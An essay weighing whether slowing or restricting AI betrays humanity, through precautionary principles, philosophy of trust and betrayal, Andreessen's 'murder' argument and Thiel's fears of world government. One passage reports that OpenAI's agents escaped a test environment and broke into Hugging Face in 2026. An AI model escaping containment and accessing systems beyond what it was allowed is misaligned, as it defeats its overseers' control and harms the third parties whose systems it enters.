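# Is caution about AI a betrayal of humanity?

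## What precaution, trust and betrayal mean

Some people hold that anyone who slows or restricts artificial intelligence (AI) betrays humanity, because the delay harms people whom AI could have helped. Others hold that AI should be handled carefully for humanity's sake, because it might kill people in great numbers or end human control over the future.

The dispute grew louder in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He published a sequel on 30 November. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data. The company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights, the numbers that make up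 the trained system, and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits what its makers intend. Lotz also describes a "snowball" of similar warnings from executives, researchers and the wider public, and growing calls in Washington for new restrictions.

### Precaution

Taking a precaution means giving something up now to guard against a harm that is possible but unproven. For example, households buy smoke alarms even though most houses never catch fire.

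Precaution as a principle of government is usually traced to West German environmental policy of the 1970s, where officials called it the *Vorsorgeprinzip* (*Vorsorge* means roughly care taken in advance). Its best-known international wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not cite a lack of "full scientific certainty" as their reason for putting off "cost-effective" protective measures. This is the weak form of the precautionary principle, and it requires less than its reputation suggests. It rules out only that one reason for inaction, so a government that declines to act for some other reason, for instance because the measure would do more harm than the threat, has not broken it.

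The strong form came six years later. In January 1998, thirty-two scientists, lawyers, activists and others from the United States, Canada and Europe met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. In their statement, published by the Science and Environmental Health Network as *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), they called for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if science has not fully established cause and effect. Unlike the Rio wording, the statement does not require the threatened harm to be serious or the measures to be cost-effective. The participants added that the proponent of an activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". Under the Rio wording, a regulator may restrict a new pesticide before the proof of harm is complete, whereas on the strong reading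 of Wingspread, the manufacturer may not sell it until they have shown that it is safe.

Disputes about the strong form of the principle often overlook the rest of the statement that set it out. The statement calls for a process that is "open, informed and democratic", includes the people a decision might affect, and considers every alternative, including no action. So even the most demanding version of the principle was not meant to give a closed committee a veto. Whether the rule can guide decisions at all is a separate question, since critics object that precautions carry risks too.

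"Caution about AI" covers acts that have little in common except their motive. A developer may test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, or release it to a small group before everybody else. The federal law that Amodei proposes, as Lotz summarises it, would require risk assessments, tests, audits and embedded evaluators, who at Anthropic have access much like an employee's. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors without human guidance, and provide for pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic has taken a small step of this kind itself. After training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable.

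Other people want much more. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill for a federal moratorium on new AI data centres until strong national safeguards exist. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want to make it illegal worldwide for AI companies to carry on as they do now. An essay for Human Progress, a website that celebrates technological advance, quotes an earlier article in which Yudkowsky asked governments to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Amodei opposes a halt, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable".

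An accusation of betrayal may be fair against a worldwide ban enforced by airstrikes but not against a two-week delay. Likewise, a good argument for testing is not an argument for a ban. Much of the public debate goes wrong because one side attacks prohibition while the other defends audits.

### Trust and distrust

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Baier remarked on a "strange silence" about trust in moral philosophy and drew the distinction from which most later work starts, between trusting people and merely relying on them. Someone who trusts another person depends on that person's good will. Immanuel Kant's neighbours merely relied on his regular habits when they used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them, because they were counting on his routine and not on his good will. Baier's first definition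 of trust is "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will".

Baier models trust on entrusting, in which one person leaves something valuable in another's care, with some discretion about how to look after it. The trusted person can therefore fail by doing too much as well as too little. Her example is a babysitter who decides the nursery would look better in purple and paints it. Even if he means well, he has acted in an untrustworthy way, because nobody entrusted him with the decor. Someone who proposes to restrict a technology on behalf of humanity could likewise go beyond what they were entrusted with.

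She also gives an example of how precautions can take the place of trust. Someone has poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop, and people who may have no choice but to keep buying there now count on the security guards to frighten poisoners off. "We can still rely where we no longer trust," she writes. The suspicion that safeguards express distrust also has respectable support in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*. According to that entry, someone who trusts may try to reduce the risk by monitoring and constraining the other person, but perhaps past a certain threshold, the more of this she does, the less she trusts.

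Good will is a poor basis for defining trust. People trust strangers without presuming they have any, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting her. Richard Holton, who supplied the trickster example, proposed in 1994 that trust is a stance in which we treat another person as responsible for what she does and are ready to feel betrayed if she fails. This describes the experience of trust well but is less useful for judging when the feeling of betrayal is justified. Karen Jones objected that a person may fail by pure accident, and then a sense of betrayal is out of place.

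Katherine Hawley (2014) explains trust and distrust in terms of commitment. On her account, we trust someone to do something when we believe she has a commitment to do it and we rely on her to meet it. We distrust her when we believe she has the commitment but don't rely on her to meet it. Commitments can be explicit or implicit, and a role can create them without a formal agreement. The account explains why distrust is more than a lack of reliance. Few people rely on their friends for champagne on weekdays, and the friends have no reason to take offence because they have no commitment to provide it. The University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* gives the example of a doctor who has no commitment to prescribe opioids. He does not deserve distrust for suggesting another treatment, but he would if he neglected his patient's health.

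Tallant's *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* (2017) argues against Hawley's account and then offers a repair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes a counterexample from Jason D'Cruz, who imagines a financier who buys insurance that pays out if borrowers default. The financier believes that the borrowers have a commitment to repay, but he does not rely on them to keep it. By Hawley's definition he distrusts them, yet that seems the wrong word for what he is doing. The case suggests that distrust also requires a judgement that these people will not live up to their commitment, so taking a safeguard without that judgement is not distrust.

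In Andrew Kirton's example, an enlisted sailor struggling in the water after a shipwreck trusted his rescuers to ignore their duty to save the officers first, since the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats. The rescuers kept to their duty, and he felt betrayed. His feeling may not have been justified, but the case shows how a drowning person can feel betrayed by an official who follows every rule.

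### Can anyone betray humanity?

The Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit would say that caution about AI cannot be a betrayal of humanity. In *On Betrayal* (2017), he distinguishes thick relations, which hold between family members, friends, fellow believers and fellow citizens who share a history, from the thin relations people have with strangers and humanity at large. Betrayal is the breaking of a thick relation. The New York Review of Books quotes him: "where there is no thick relation there is no betrayal". On this view, a person can do humanity a terrible wrong without betraying it.

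Margalit applies the distinction between thick and thin relations to the swindler Bernard Madoff, who was Jewish. In his view, Madoff did an equal moral wrong whether he cheated a gentile or a Jewish acquaintance, but he also betrayed the Jewish acquaintance. Hawkins, in *Avishai Margalit. On Betrayal* (2018), finds this hard to accept, because it seems to imply that defrauding people who trust you simply as a person is a lesser offence. Ashenden and Hess, in *Think and thin* (2022), reject the terms thick and thin for sorting relations and prefer Judith Shklar's more political account of betrayal.

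The best counterexample comes from the reviewer in The New York Review of Books. Britain agreed at Munich in 1938 to hand part of Czechoslovakia to Hitler. Relations between Britons and Czechs were thin; Neville Chamberlain spoke of a faraway country of which his people knew nothing. Clement Attlee nevertheless told Parliament that a democratic people had been "betrayed", and the reviewer thinks he was right, which seems correct. The example doesn't quite support the idea of betraying humanity, though, because the reviewer allows that Attlee may have thought all democrats were bound to one another, and that is a much stronger tie than belonging to the same species. It does support a looser requirement than Margalit's. The parties need not share a history, but they must have some connection that gives one a claim on the other.

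Put together with the work on trust, this yields four conditions for betrayal:

1. A relationship or role connects the two parties. A promise will do, or an office, or a profession.
2. The person betrayed had a legitimate expectation. Hoping is not enough, and neither is counting on somebody who never took the matter on. Baier (1994), in *The possibility of sustaining trust*, treats it as uncontroversial that betraying trust "which one has encouraged" is a grave moral wrong.
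3. The other party broke faith knowingly. Carr, in *Self-trust within trust-betrayal*, calls betrayal an intentional violation of trust. Accidents and honest mistakes fall outside it, though someone who takes care not to find out what she is doing presumably does not escape.
4. The person betrayed lost something that mattered, or came to stand in danger of losing it.

It is unclear whether groups such as companies and governments can be parties to trust. Hawley was sceptical, mainly because she thought the distinction between trust and reliance, so important between individuals, does not carry over to groups, as Bennett (2023) explains in *Trusting groups*. For a company or government, we can often avoid this difficulty by naming the people who made a promise or hold an office, but we cannot do so for humanity because it has never appointed anyone to speak for it.

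### The pharmacist's cabinet

A pharmacist keeps her morphine in a locked cabinet, so customers with a prescription wait three minutes while she fetches the key. Is this precaution an insult to them?

On a strict reading of Hawley's definition, she may have distrusted her customers, because they have a commitment not to steal, as everybody does, and she declines to rely on it. But she is in the same position as D'Cruz's financier. She has formed no opinion about the man at the counter. She knows that many people pass through the shop in a year, that one of them may be desperate, and that stolen morphine can kill. The lock applies to everyone, and most customers, if they thought about it, would want it there. If she instead left the cabinet open most of the day and locked it whenever somebody poor or foreign came in, she would be judging particular people as likely thieves without evidence,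 and they could fairly take offence.

Betrayal requires a good deal more. Suppose a man with advanced cancer comes in at closing time with a valid prescription. The pharmacist's job is to dispense it, and he has planned his night around her doing so. She sees that the prescription is in order but doesn't feel like opening the cabinet again, so she tells him she has run out and goes home. He spends the night in agony. This case meets all four conditions, so it can be called a betrayal.

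If any one of these conditions is missing, the word "betrayal" no longer fits. If the patient has no prescription, he has no claim on the pharmacist's morphine, however bad his pain. If she honestly misreads the date and turns him away, she has made a mistake, perhaps a serious one for which she should answer, but she has not betrayed him. If forged prescriptions are circulating in the town and she phones the doctor before opening the cabinet, her caution leaves him in pain for another hour. That harm is real, and whether the caution justifies it depends on how common the forgeries are and how quickly she makes the call.

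The comparison with morphine is limited because pharmacists know quite precisely what morphine does, while the treatments a faster AI might discover do not exist yet, so no patient has a prescription for them. Experts also disagree about how dangerous the AI would be.

### Three charges, and a fourth claim

People who call caution about AI a betrayal tend to treat three different accusations as one. Each needs its own evidence, and any one of them could be true while the others are false.

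One accusation is that caution abandons people who could be saved. Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist, wrote in a 2023 manifesto that deaths AI could have prevented are a form of murder. If AI could have saved those lives, the loss is real. Whether it is also a betrayal depends on the relationship and the expectations involved, including who had undertaken to deliver AI sooner, and to whom. A stranger who fails to help a sick man may do as much harm as a friend who walks out on him, but only the friend betrays him.

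Another accusation is that caution shows distrust of people, as though they were unfit to handle powerful knowledge. The Human Progress essay describes the wish to restrain AI as a fear of knowledge itself, and compares it to H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, in which scientists uncover things that nobody should have learned. Groundless distrust does hurt people, but distrusting someone is not the same as betraying them, and it matters who is distrusted. A law that requires companies to admit auditors expresses, at most, distrust of the companies, not of the public. Distrust of the machines is a separate matter. The essay quotes the physicist David Deutsch as saying, apparently half in jest, that "the idea that AIs are somehow more dangerous than humans is racist", a remark that has force only if suspicion can wrong AI systems.

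The remaining accusation is that caution takes power away from people and gives it to whoever controls access to AI. The investor Peter Thiel, for example, has argued that fear of catastrophe could usher in a world government. This accusation involves a clear relationship of trust, because officials hold their powers on behalf of others. They can betray that trust in the same way as Baier's babysitter, by going beyond what they were entrusted with, perhaps with the best intentions. A licensing rule that let three large companies carry on at full speed and shut out everyone else would be open to this complaint, even if it delayed no cures. Anthropic's 14-day wait may delay something, but it takes no power from the public.

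The same conditions apply to people who build AI quickly. Amodei holds that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who make it. A company that promised the public it would test its models, then knowingly skipped the tests and caused harm as a result, would meet all four conditions, and more clearly than most of the cautious acts that are called betrayals.

The claim that worries about AI are overblown shows, by itself, only that caution is a mistake, though people often offer it as further proof of betrayal. A pharmacist who guards against forged prescriptions that turn out not to exist has wasted her customers' time, and they may reasonably ask her to stop. To show that she betrayed them, one would have to prove that she knew there were no forgeries and kept the cabinet shut for some reason of her own.

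## The charge that slowing AI abandons people it could save

The best-known version of this charge comes from Marc Andreessen, whose firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths AI would have prevented, had it not been stopped, are "a form of murder". He thinks medicine is in the "stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together. He also lists car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire as causes of death that AI can fix.

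The text reads like a creed, and Jones (2023), in *Marc Andreessen just dropped a 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'*, counted the phrase "We believe" 113 times, but it also contains a theory of growth. Andreessen says growth comes only from more people, more natural resources and better technology. Because populations in developed countries are falling and resources are limited, he argues, lasting growth has to come from technology. He calls the combination of technology and free markets the "techno-capital machine", a term he takes from the philosopher Nick Land, and says that far from being anti-human, it "may be the most pro-human thing there is". He also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its economic value and everyone else gets the other 98%. If that holds for AI, slowing it down takes far more from the public than from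 investors.

Andreessen says he believes in accelerationism, which he defines as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". The word links him to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement whose followers believe that developing technology quickly, especially AI, is the only way to save humanity. They call their opponents "decels". 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* pointed out that he had "e/acc" in his Twitter handle and linked to two of the movement's anonymous leaders. Their accounts come first in his list of the "patron saints" of techno-optimism.

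"Our enemies are not bad people – but rather bad ideas," Andreessen writes, and he counts existential risk, tech ethics, trust and safety, and the precautionary principle among them. He describes the people who hold these ideas as "captured" and wants to help them escape. This is hard to reconcile with his talk of murder. Only people commit murder, and someone who acts on a false idea in the hope of saving lives is not much like a murderer. Perhaps Andreessen means only that the deaths are as great a loss as murders would be, which is far more plausible but is no longer an accusation against anyone.

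Andreessen has not retreated from the manifesto. On 1 January 2026 his firm reposted a 2023 podcast episode about it, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*. In May 2026 the podcaster Joe Rogan challenged him to sell AI to the public. After some stammering, he described it as a kind of alchemy that turns sand into thought, as he had in 2023. *Nie rządzi żadną firmą, słucha się go Trump* (2026), a profile in the Polish outlet Spider's Web, criticises him for giving no example of how AI would make anything better for anyone. It also cites a Bloomberg report that White House officials and Republican advisers in Congress call his firm before they act on anything related to AI. The White House denies this.

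After Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, President Donald Trump said that slowing down would play into the hands of China and his political opponents, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told Trump by phone in front of a conference audience, "We're not going to let that happen, sir." This argument is about rivalry and doesn't depend on whether AI cures anyone.

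### Knowledge as the way humans survive

The 2026 essay for Human Progress bases the charge on a more fundamental argument, drawing on David Deutsch's observation that a winter night in Oxford, where he lives, can kill any human without clothing or other technology. Clothes, houses, farms, hospitals and sewers, rather than nature, support human life in Oxfordshire, and people had to work out how to make all of them. The essay adds that as recently as 1900, life expectancy was about half what it is today, and that more than 99% of the species that ever existed have died out. If humans depend on knowledge to survive, then fearing its growth means fearing what keeps them alive and turning against what makes them human.

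The essayist contrasts this with an image from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in a 2019 paper compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Deutsch answers that each white ball "reduces the number of black balls in the jar". For example, an asteroid like the one that wiped out about three-quarters of all species 66 million years ago would be far less dangerous to a species able to deflect it. The essayist accepts that AI could cause mass death, but on this view stagnation is "an even surer death knell".

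Deutsch is right that knowledge removes dangers as well as creating them. But the order of discovery matters, because a protective discovery helps only if it comes before the dangerous one it would have neutralised. People who want to pace AI so that safety research can catch up are asking for the protective discoveries to come first. They are also pursuing knowledge, since someone who spends two months studying how a model behaves ends up knowing more than someone who does not.

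Timescale is another difficulty with the charge. Asteroids and the expansion of the sun are good reasons never to give up on technology, but they hardly count against a delay of six weeks, or even ten years. Pandemics are a better example, because the next one could come at any time.

The essayist finally argues that anyone who is optimistic about human intelligence should be optimistic about artificial intelligence too. This does not follow, because intelligence has mostly benefited the creatures that had it, and the intelligence of sailors did not help the dodo. Whether people benefit from an AI's intelligence depends on what the AI is trying to do, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody yet knows how to build concern for human beings into an AI.

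### The proactionary principle

Accelerationists can also appeal to the proactionary principle. The philosopher Max More proposed this rule for making decisions as a rival to the precautionary principle after a 2004 summit held by the Extropy Institute, a group devoted to improving the human condition through technology. *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) starts from the claim that people's freedom to innovate is "highly valuable, even critical, to humanity". It therefore places the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology, whereas the Wingspread statement had placed it on those who want to introduce one.

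It follows that decision-makers must count the costs of restrictions and lost opportunities as fully as direct harms. They must also treat natural and technological risks on the same basis, so that a death from infection counts as much as a death caused by a machine. They must put known threats before hypothetical ones and impose a restriction only if the harm is both severe and significantly probable. Any restriction must be proportionate to the threat and reviewed later. Econlib (2007) traces these duties to the economic idea of opportunity cost, under which the progress people never see because somebody blocked a change is as much a cost as the losses they do see.

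More's principle allows more caution than the manifesto does. He wants people to check new technologies for harm and remove harmful ones where necessary. He also gives irreversible harms priority over temporary ones, and extinction is irreversible. But he puts immediate threats before distant ones and more certain threats before less certain ones, and cancer is both more immediate and more certain than a rogue AI. Whether his principle supports restricting AI therefore depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten can support restrictions and still follow the principle.

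The principle is weakest where More relies on repairing harm after it happens. He prefers compensation and remedies to prohibition, and he praises the common law for holding people liable for the injuries they cause. This works for pesticides and apples, but a catastrophe from which nobody recovers leaves no one to compensate, and proof of such a harm would come too late to prevent it.

### The murder argument, premise by premise

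More's complaint is that cautious people do their accounts badly. Andreessen's accusation is much graver, and it needs an argument of its own:

1. AI will save lives.
2. Slowing AI down stops it from saving some of those lives.
3. Anyone who stops a rescue kills the person it would have saved.
4. Therefore anyone who slows AI down kills people.

AI will very probably save lives, but it might also take them. Fortune (2023) raised this in reply to the manifesto, asking about "the lives that AI could just as theoretically end". Ambulances occasionally run people over, but an ambulance service is still worth having because it clearly saves far more people than it hurts. People disagree about whether the same is true of advanced AI.

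Whether slowing AI stops it from saving people depends on which AI slows down. Fortune asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown in science and medicine. That question was fair in 2023 but is more awkward now, because Amodei wants to pace general-purpose systems that drug researchers could also use. Existing models would stay in use, however. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, insists in ynet's *אחרי סוף השבוע המטורף* that pacing does not mean stopping. The analyst Gene Munster likened the proposed slowdown to driving at 195 miles an hour instead of 200.

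Even a small delay could lead to more deaths. If AI could eventually save a thousand lives a day, reaching that point a week late would mean seven thousand more deaths. But Andreessen's claim that *any* deceleration leads to deaths is too strong, because haste can also cause delays. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August, OpenAI halted much of its development work for two weeks. If OpenAI had prevented the break-in by first spending three days on better containment, that slowdown would have saved time.

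### Killing, letting die and stopping a rescue

The claim that stopping a rescue is killing looks like the weakest part of the argument. Most people think killing is worse than letting die. The encyclopedia article *Killing and letting die* (2001) observes that when we give nothing to famine relief, we may feel somewhat guilty, but "we do not consider ourselves murderers".

Some philosophers think common sense is mistaken here. James Rachels imagined two men, Smith and Jones, who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones comes in to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. Jones seems no better than Smith, and Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. In *Killing and Starving to Death* (1979), he called this the Equivalence Thesis and admitted it was radical. The thesis would help Andreessen's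 argument, but it would also condemn rich people who could pay for food or medicine and don't, including Andreessen himself, whose fortune Axios put at around $1.8 billion in *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says*.

Accelerationists can do without the Equivalence Thesis, because someone who stops a rescue does more than fail to help, though it is hard to say how much more. Philippa Foot distinguished doing harm from allowing it by how a person is related to the sequence of events that ends in harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains that, on her account, people do harm if they start the sequence or keep it going when it would otherwise have stopped. They merely allow harm if they fail to stop the sequence, or if they remove a barrier that would have stopped it. A person who holds back a rescuer removes a barrier, so on Foot's account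 he merely allows the death.

That seems too lenient. In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, McMahan examined cases in which somebody takes away life-saving aid or protection. In one, a person leaps from a burning building and a firefighter puts a self-standing net underneath, then runs off to help elsewhere. If the person's enemy then takes the net away, surely the enemy has killed him. In another, a man learns that his accountant, through a misunderstanding, is about to give away a tenth of the man's income to save people in a remote village. He phones to cancel the payment. That is mean, but he seems only to have let the villagers die.

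McMahan thinks that taking aid away counts as letting die only if the person who takes it away also provided it, and only if the aid either needs more from him to keep working or has not yet begun to work. The man with the accountant meets these conditions, but the enemy does not, because he didn't provide the net.

Applied to AI, the test distinguishes two cases that Andreessen treats as one. An AI company that holds back its own model withholds its own aid before that aid has begun to work, and at most it lets people die. A government that forbids a willing company to build a model blocks aid that someone else would have given, which is closer to what the man who moved the net did. The accusation is therefore weakest against Anthropic's decision to delay its own training and strongest against a ban.

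McMahan's net is already under the falling man, whereas a drug that some future model might discover does not yet exist, so Matthew Hanser's account may fit better. He treats "preventing people from being saved" as distinct from both doing harm and merely allowing it. In his view, it is as bad as letting someone die, other things being equal, and worse if the person who blocks the aid does not own it. This again makes a ban harder to justify than self-restraint.

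Not every philosopher thinks these classifications should matter so much. In a passage reproduced on the quotation page *doing and allowing*, McMahan himself doubts that how somebody acts on one occasion could matter more than a whole human life. Either way, blocking a rescue can be as bad as doing harm, and the premise is much stronger than it looks. But it only establishes killing, and people also kill in self-defence and by accident. To show that the killing is murder, Andreessen needs to address the state of mind of the person who stopped the rescue.

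### The lifeguard and the boat

A swimmer is drowning off a beach. A lifeguard who has made this rescue many times runs to help, but a man who hates the swimmer holds her back until the swimmer drowns. Though he never goes near the water, he has murdered the swimmer or done something just as bad.

Suppose a fisherman is clinging to an upturned dinghy a mile from harbour in a storm. A new rescue boat is at the quay with twenty people aboard, most of whom did not ask to be there. Nobody has ever tried its design at sea. The owner wants to leave at once, but the harbourmaster has looked at the hull and believes it will split in the first big wave, so she holds the boat for an hour while an engineer inspects it. He finds that the hull is sound, but by then the fisherman has drowned.

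The harbourmaster also stopped a rescue, and the boat was not hers. By McMahan's test she may even have killed the fisherman. Yet hardly anyone would put her in the same class as the man on the beach.

Andreessen's argument assumes that advanced AI will be safe, that it will save the people it is meant to save, and that it will endanger only people who have agreed to the risk. If it goes as badly wrong as Yudkowsky expects, it will kill billions of people who never chose to build it, along with the patients it was meant to cure.

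Let *n* be the number of people aboard the boat, *m* the number who will drown during the inspection, and *p* the chance that the boat, if it sails uninspected, sinks and drowns everyone, including those it went out to save. Assume that a sound boat saves everybody and that the inspection catches any flaw. Sailing at once then loses *p*(*n* + *m*) lives on average and waiting loses *m*, so waiting loses fewer whenever *p* is greater than *m*/(*n* + *m*). With twenty aboard and one in the water, the threshold is 1/21, a little under 5%. With twenty aboard and a hundred in the water, it is about 83%, so holding the boat over a 10% risk would be a terrible mistake.

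Ynet reports that Altman told interviewers that even a 10% risk of a catastrophic outcome is unacceptable. If that catastrophe would kill everyone, the risk falls on all of humanity, while delay harms only the people who die waiting for AI that could have saved them. Ten per cent is then far too high. An accelerationist who disagrees has to argue that the risk is much lower, or that safety checks made during the delay would find nothing. The second argument deserves more attention than it gets, because if nobody knows how to check AI for such dangers, people would die during the delay without anyone being made safer.

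The harbourmaster was wrong about the hull, but she is not a murderer. Murder, in the ordinary sense, requires an intention to kill, or at least indifference to whether somebody dies, and she was trying to keep twenty people alive. Warren Quinn, another philosopher who defends the distinction between doing and allowing harm, held that blame for violating someone's rights depends heavily on "motive and expected harm". Her motive was good, and she expected less harm from waiting than from sailing. People who sincerely believe that racing ahead with AI would kill far more people than it saved are not murderers either, even if their belief is false and many people die because of the delay.

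Holding the boat is probably not betrayal either. A harbourmaster's job includes keeping unsafe boats in port, so the fisherman could not legitimately expect her to send one she thought would sink, and she did not knowingly break faith with him. A promise might change this. Suppose she had radioed him that the boat was coming whatever happened, and he had waved away a passing trawler because of it. By then holding the boat, she would knowingly break a promise he had staked his life on, and he could fairly call that a betrayal, however sure she was that the boat would sink. Campaigners for slower AI have not usually made patients such a promise.

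All this depends on her believing what she says. If she owned a rival boat and invented the fault to keep a competitor in port, she would be like the man on the beach. Some people suspect the AI companies of something similar. In Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S.*, the investor Michael Burry calls the push for a slowdown "self-serving" because it would hold back competitors while advertising how powerful the companies' products are. Trump's adviser David Sacks has said that companies that really want to slow down should do so without asking permission.

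Sacks has a point, and OpenAI partly addressed it by halting work in August. Burry's suspicion is harder to test, but Tom's Guide notes that Anthropic has warned of catastrophic risks for years. Profiting from a belief does not show that someone is faking it, and the same applies to Andreessen, who stands to profit from faster AI. Many supporters of slower AI have no financial stake in it.

### Culpable carelessness

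A careful accelerationist would drop the word "murder" and make the better accusation that sincere people can still be culpably careless about the deaths they cause. Parents who treat a diabetic child with prayer instead of insulin may love the child and believe completely in what they are doing. If the child dies, most of us would still hold them responsible, because they had every reason to find out what insulin does.

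A careless regulator would demand proof that a technology could never cause harm, without asking how many people needed it or setting any limit on the review. More thinks supporters of the precautionary principle routinely behave this way. He says they assume that restrictions won't harm health, and that they obtain something like a court injunction without presenting evidence to a court or answering for the damage.

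The same accusation can be made against people who would speed up AI without examining its risks, because they are being careless with lives. Axios noticed that the words "unintended consequences" appear nowhere in Andreessen's manifesto. In *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, Marcus calls himself a techno-optimist too, but thinks that optimists should work to recognise and address the risks rather than treat those who point them out as the enemy.

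Still, the accusation is serious, and some cautious proposals answer it better than others. A careful person who wants to delay a technology would estimate how many people the delay might kill, choose the shortest test likely to find the fault, say beforehand what result would let the technology go ahead, and avoid delaying other technologies. Altman says that before any training run likely to bring a large jump in ability, OpenAI now prepares a "safety case", a document that explains why it is safe to go ahead and what monitoring the run will need. Anthropic's 14-day wait ends on a known date. By contrast, the data-centre moratorium that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez propose has no fixed end and could last six months or thirty years. Its supporters should explain who might die in the meantime.

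Yudkowsky is harder to accuse of carelessness. If superintelligence would kill everyone, no plausible number of deaths from delay could outweigh that, so he does not need to count them exactly. An accelerationist would have to show that he was careless in coming to believe it would, by ignoring evidence that anyone making such a claim should have examined.

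## The charge that caution distrusts people and concentrates power

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, also thinks Yudkowsky is doing harm. He worries less about delayed cures than about the kind of government that frightened people would accept.

Thiel made his case in four private lectures in San Francisco in September 2025, and recordings soon leaked. The Nerd Reich checked its transcripts against the audio, and its *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.‘* reports that Reuters, The Guardian and The Washington Post also confirmed they were genuine. Thiel has since written two essays with Sam Wolfe for First Things, a conservative Catholic magazine, and repeated the lectures in Rome in March 2026.

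Thiel's language is biblical. In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a tyrant who rules the world shortly before it ends. In an interview for the Hoover Institution, Thiel described Nero and perhaps Napoleon as earlier examples. Readers who do not expect an Antichrist can substitute "permanent world dictator", and the political argument stays mostly the same.

### Thiel's argument, step by step

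The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Modern technology has made catastrophe possible, and people are afraid of it.
2. Frightened people will give a great deal to anyone who promises them "peace and safety".
3. The dangers cross borders, so only a world authority seems able to deliver on the promise.
4. An authority with that much power would become totalitarian and bring science to a halt.
5. Such a state would be a worse evil than the dangers it was meant to prevent.

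Thiel does not deny the dangers. In *The Pope and the Antichrist*, published in First Things in July 2026, he and Wolfe list artificial intelligence among the "existential dangers" that young people understand and fear, along with climate change, nuclear weapons and demographic collapse. Thiel says the Antichrist's slogan is "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. Seen & Unseen quotes his explanation that it "resonates" when the only alternative seems to be Armageddon. His example of the third step is *One World or None*, a 1946 film whose makers wanted nations to unite in response to the atomic bomb. The New World quotes him calling "one-world governance" the default political solution to every existential risk, and saying that people who discuss such risks should count a "one-world totalitarian state" among them.

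He also names people he thinks are helping to bring this state about. Reason (2025) reports that he called Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who argue for world government to stop science. In the leaked recordings that Fortune (2026) quotes, he describes the Antichrist himself as a "Luddite who wants to stop all science".

The first two steps are sound enough. Reason's writer compares them to *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), in which the historian Robert Higgs argued that governments grow during emergencies and never fully shrink back afterwards. For example, American employers still deduct income tax from wages under a system Congress introduced during the Second World War.

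The third step is much weaker. States have managed some cross-border dangers without merging into one. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit reactors in countries that keep their own parliaments, courts and armies. Thiel could reply that inspections did not stop North Korea from building a bomb, and a treaty weak enough to leave every state free may indeed be too weak to catch violations. But many arrangements are possible between an imperfect treaty and a world empire, and he does not explain why adopting the treaty must eventually lead to the empire.

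People who fear AI should take the last two steps seriously, because their usual definition of existential catastrophe includes a permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would qualify. So the disagreement is partly about probabilities. If the two outcomes are equally bad, a treaty that cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by five percentage points and raised the chance of permanent tyranny by one would be worth signing, but not if the numbers were reversed. Thiel gives no numbers. He also leaves out that racing ahead could make tyranny more likely, if the first company or government to build superintelligence could then do as it liked.

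Thiel and Wolfe describe something very like this in their first essay, *Voyages to the End of the World*, published in First Things in 2025. Much of it interprets *New Atlantis*, a story by the philosopher Francis Bacon published in 1626. European sailors blown off course find the island of Bensalem, where a research college called Salomon's House has aircraft, submarines and weapons stronger than any in Europe. The college sends out spies to collect other people's discoveries, and its members decide in private which of their own to publish. Thiel and Wolfe conclude that Joabin, the courteous adviser who guides the narrator, is the Antichrist, and that Bacon's unfinished story would have ended in a "global, technocratic empire". They add that it is hard to imagine any nation conquering the planet without such technology.

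This Antichrist has the best laboratory in the world and keeps the results to himself, so he is not a Luddite. The leading AI companies are a likelier modern counterpart to Salomon's House than the people who want to audit them. Those people are asking for outside inspection, which Bensalem lacked.

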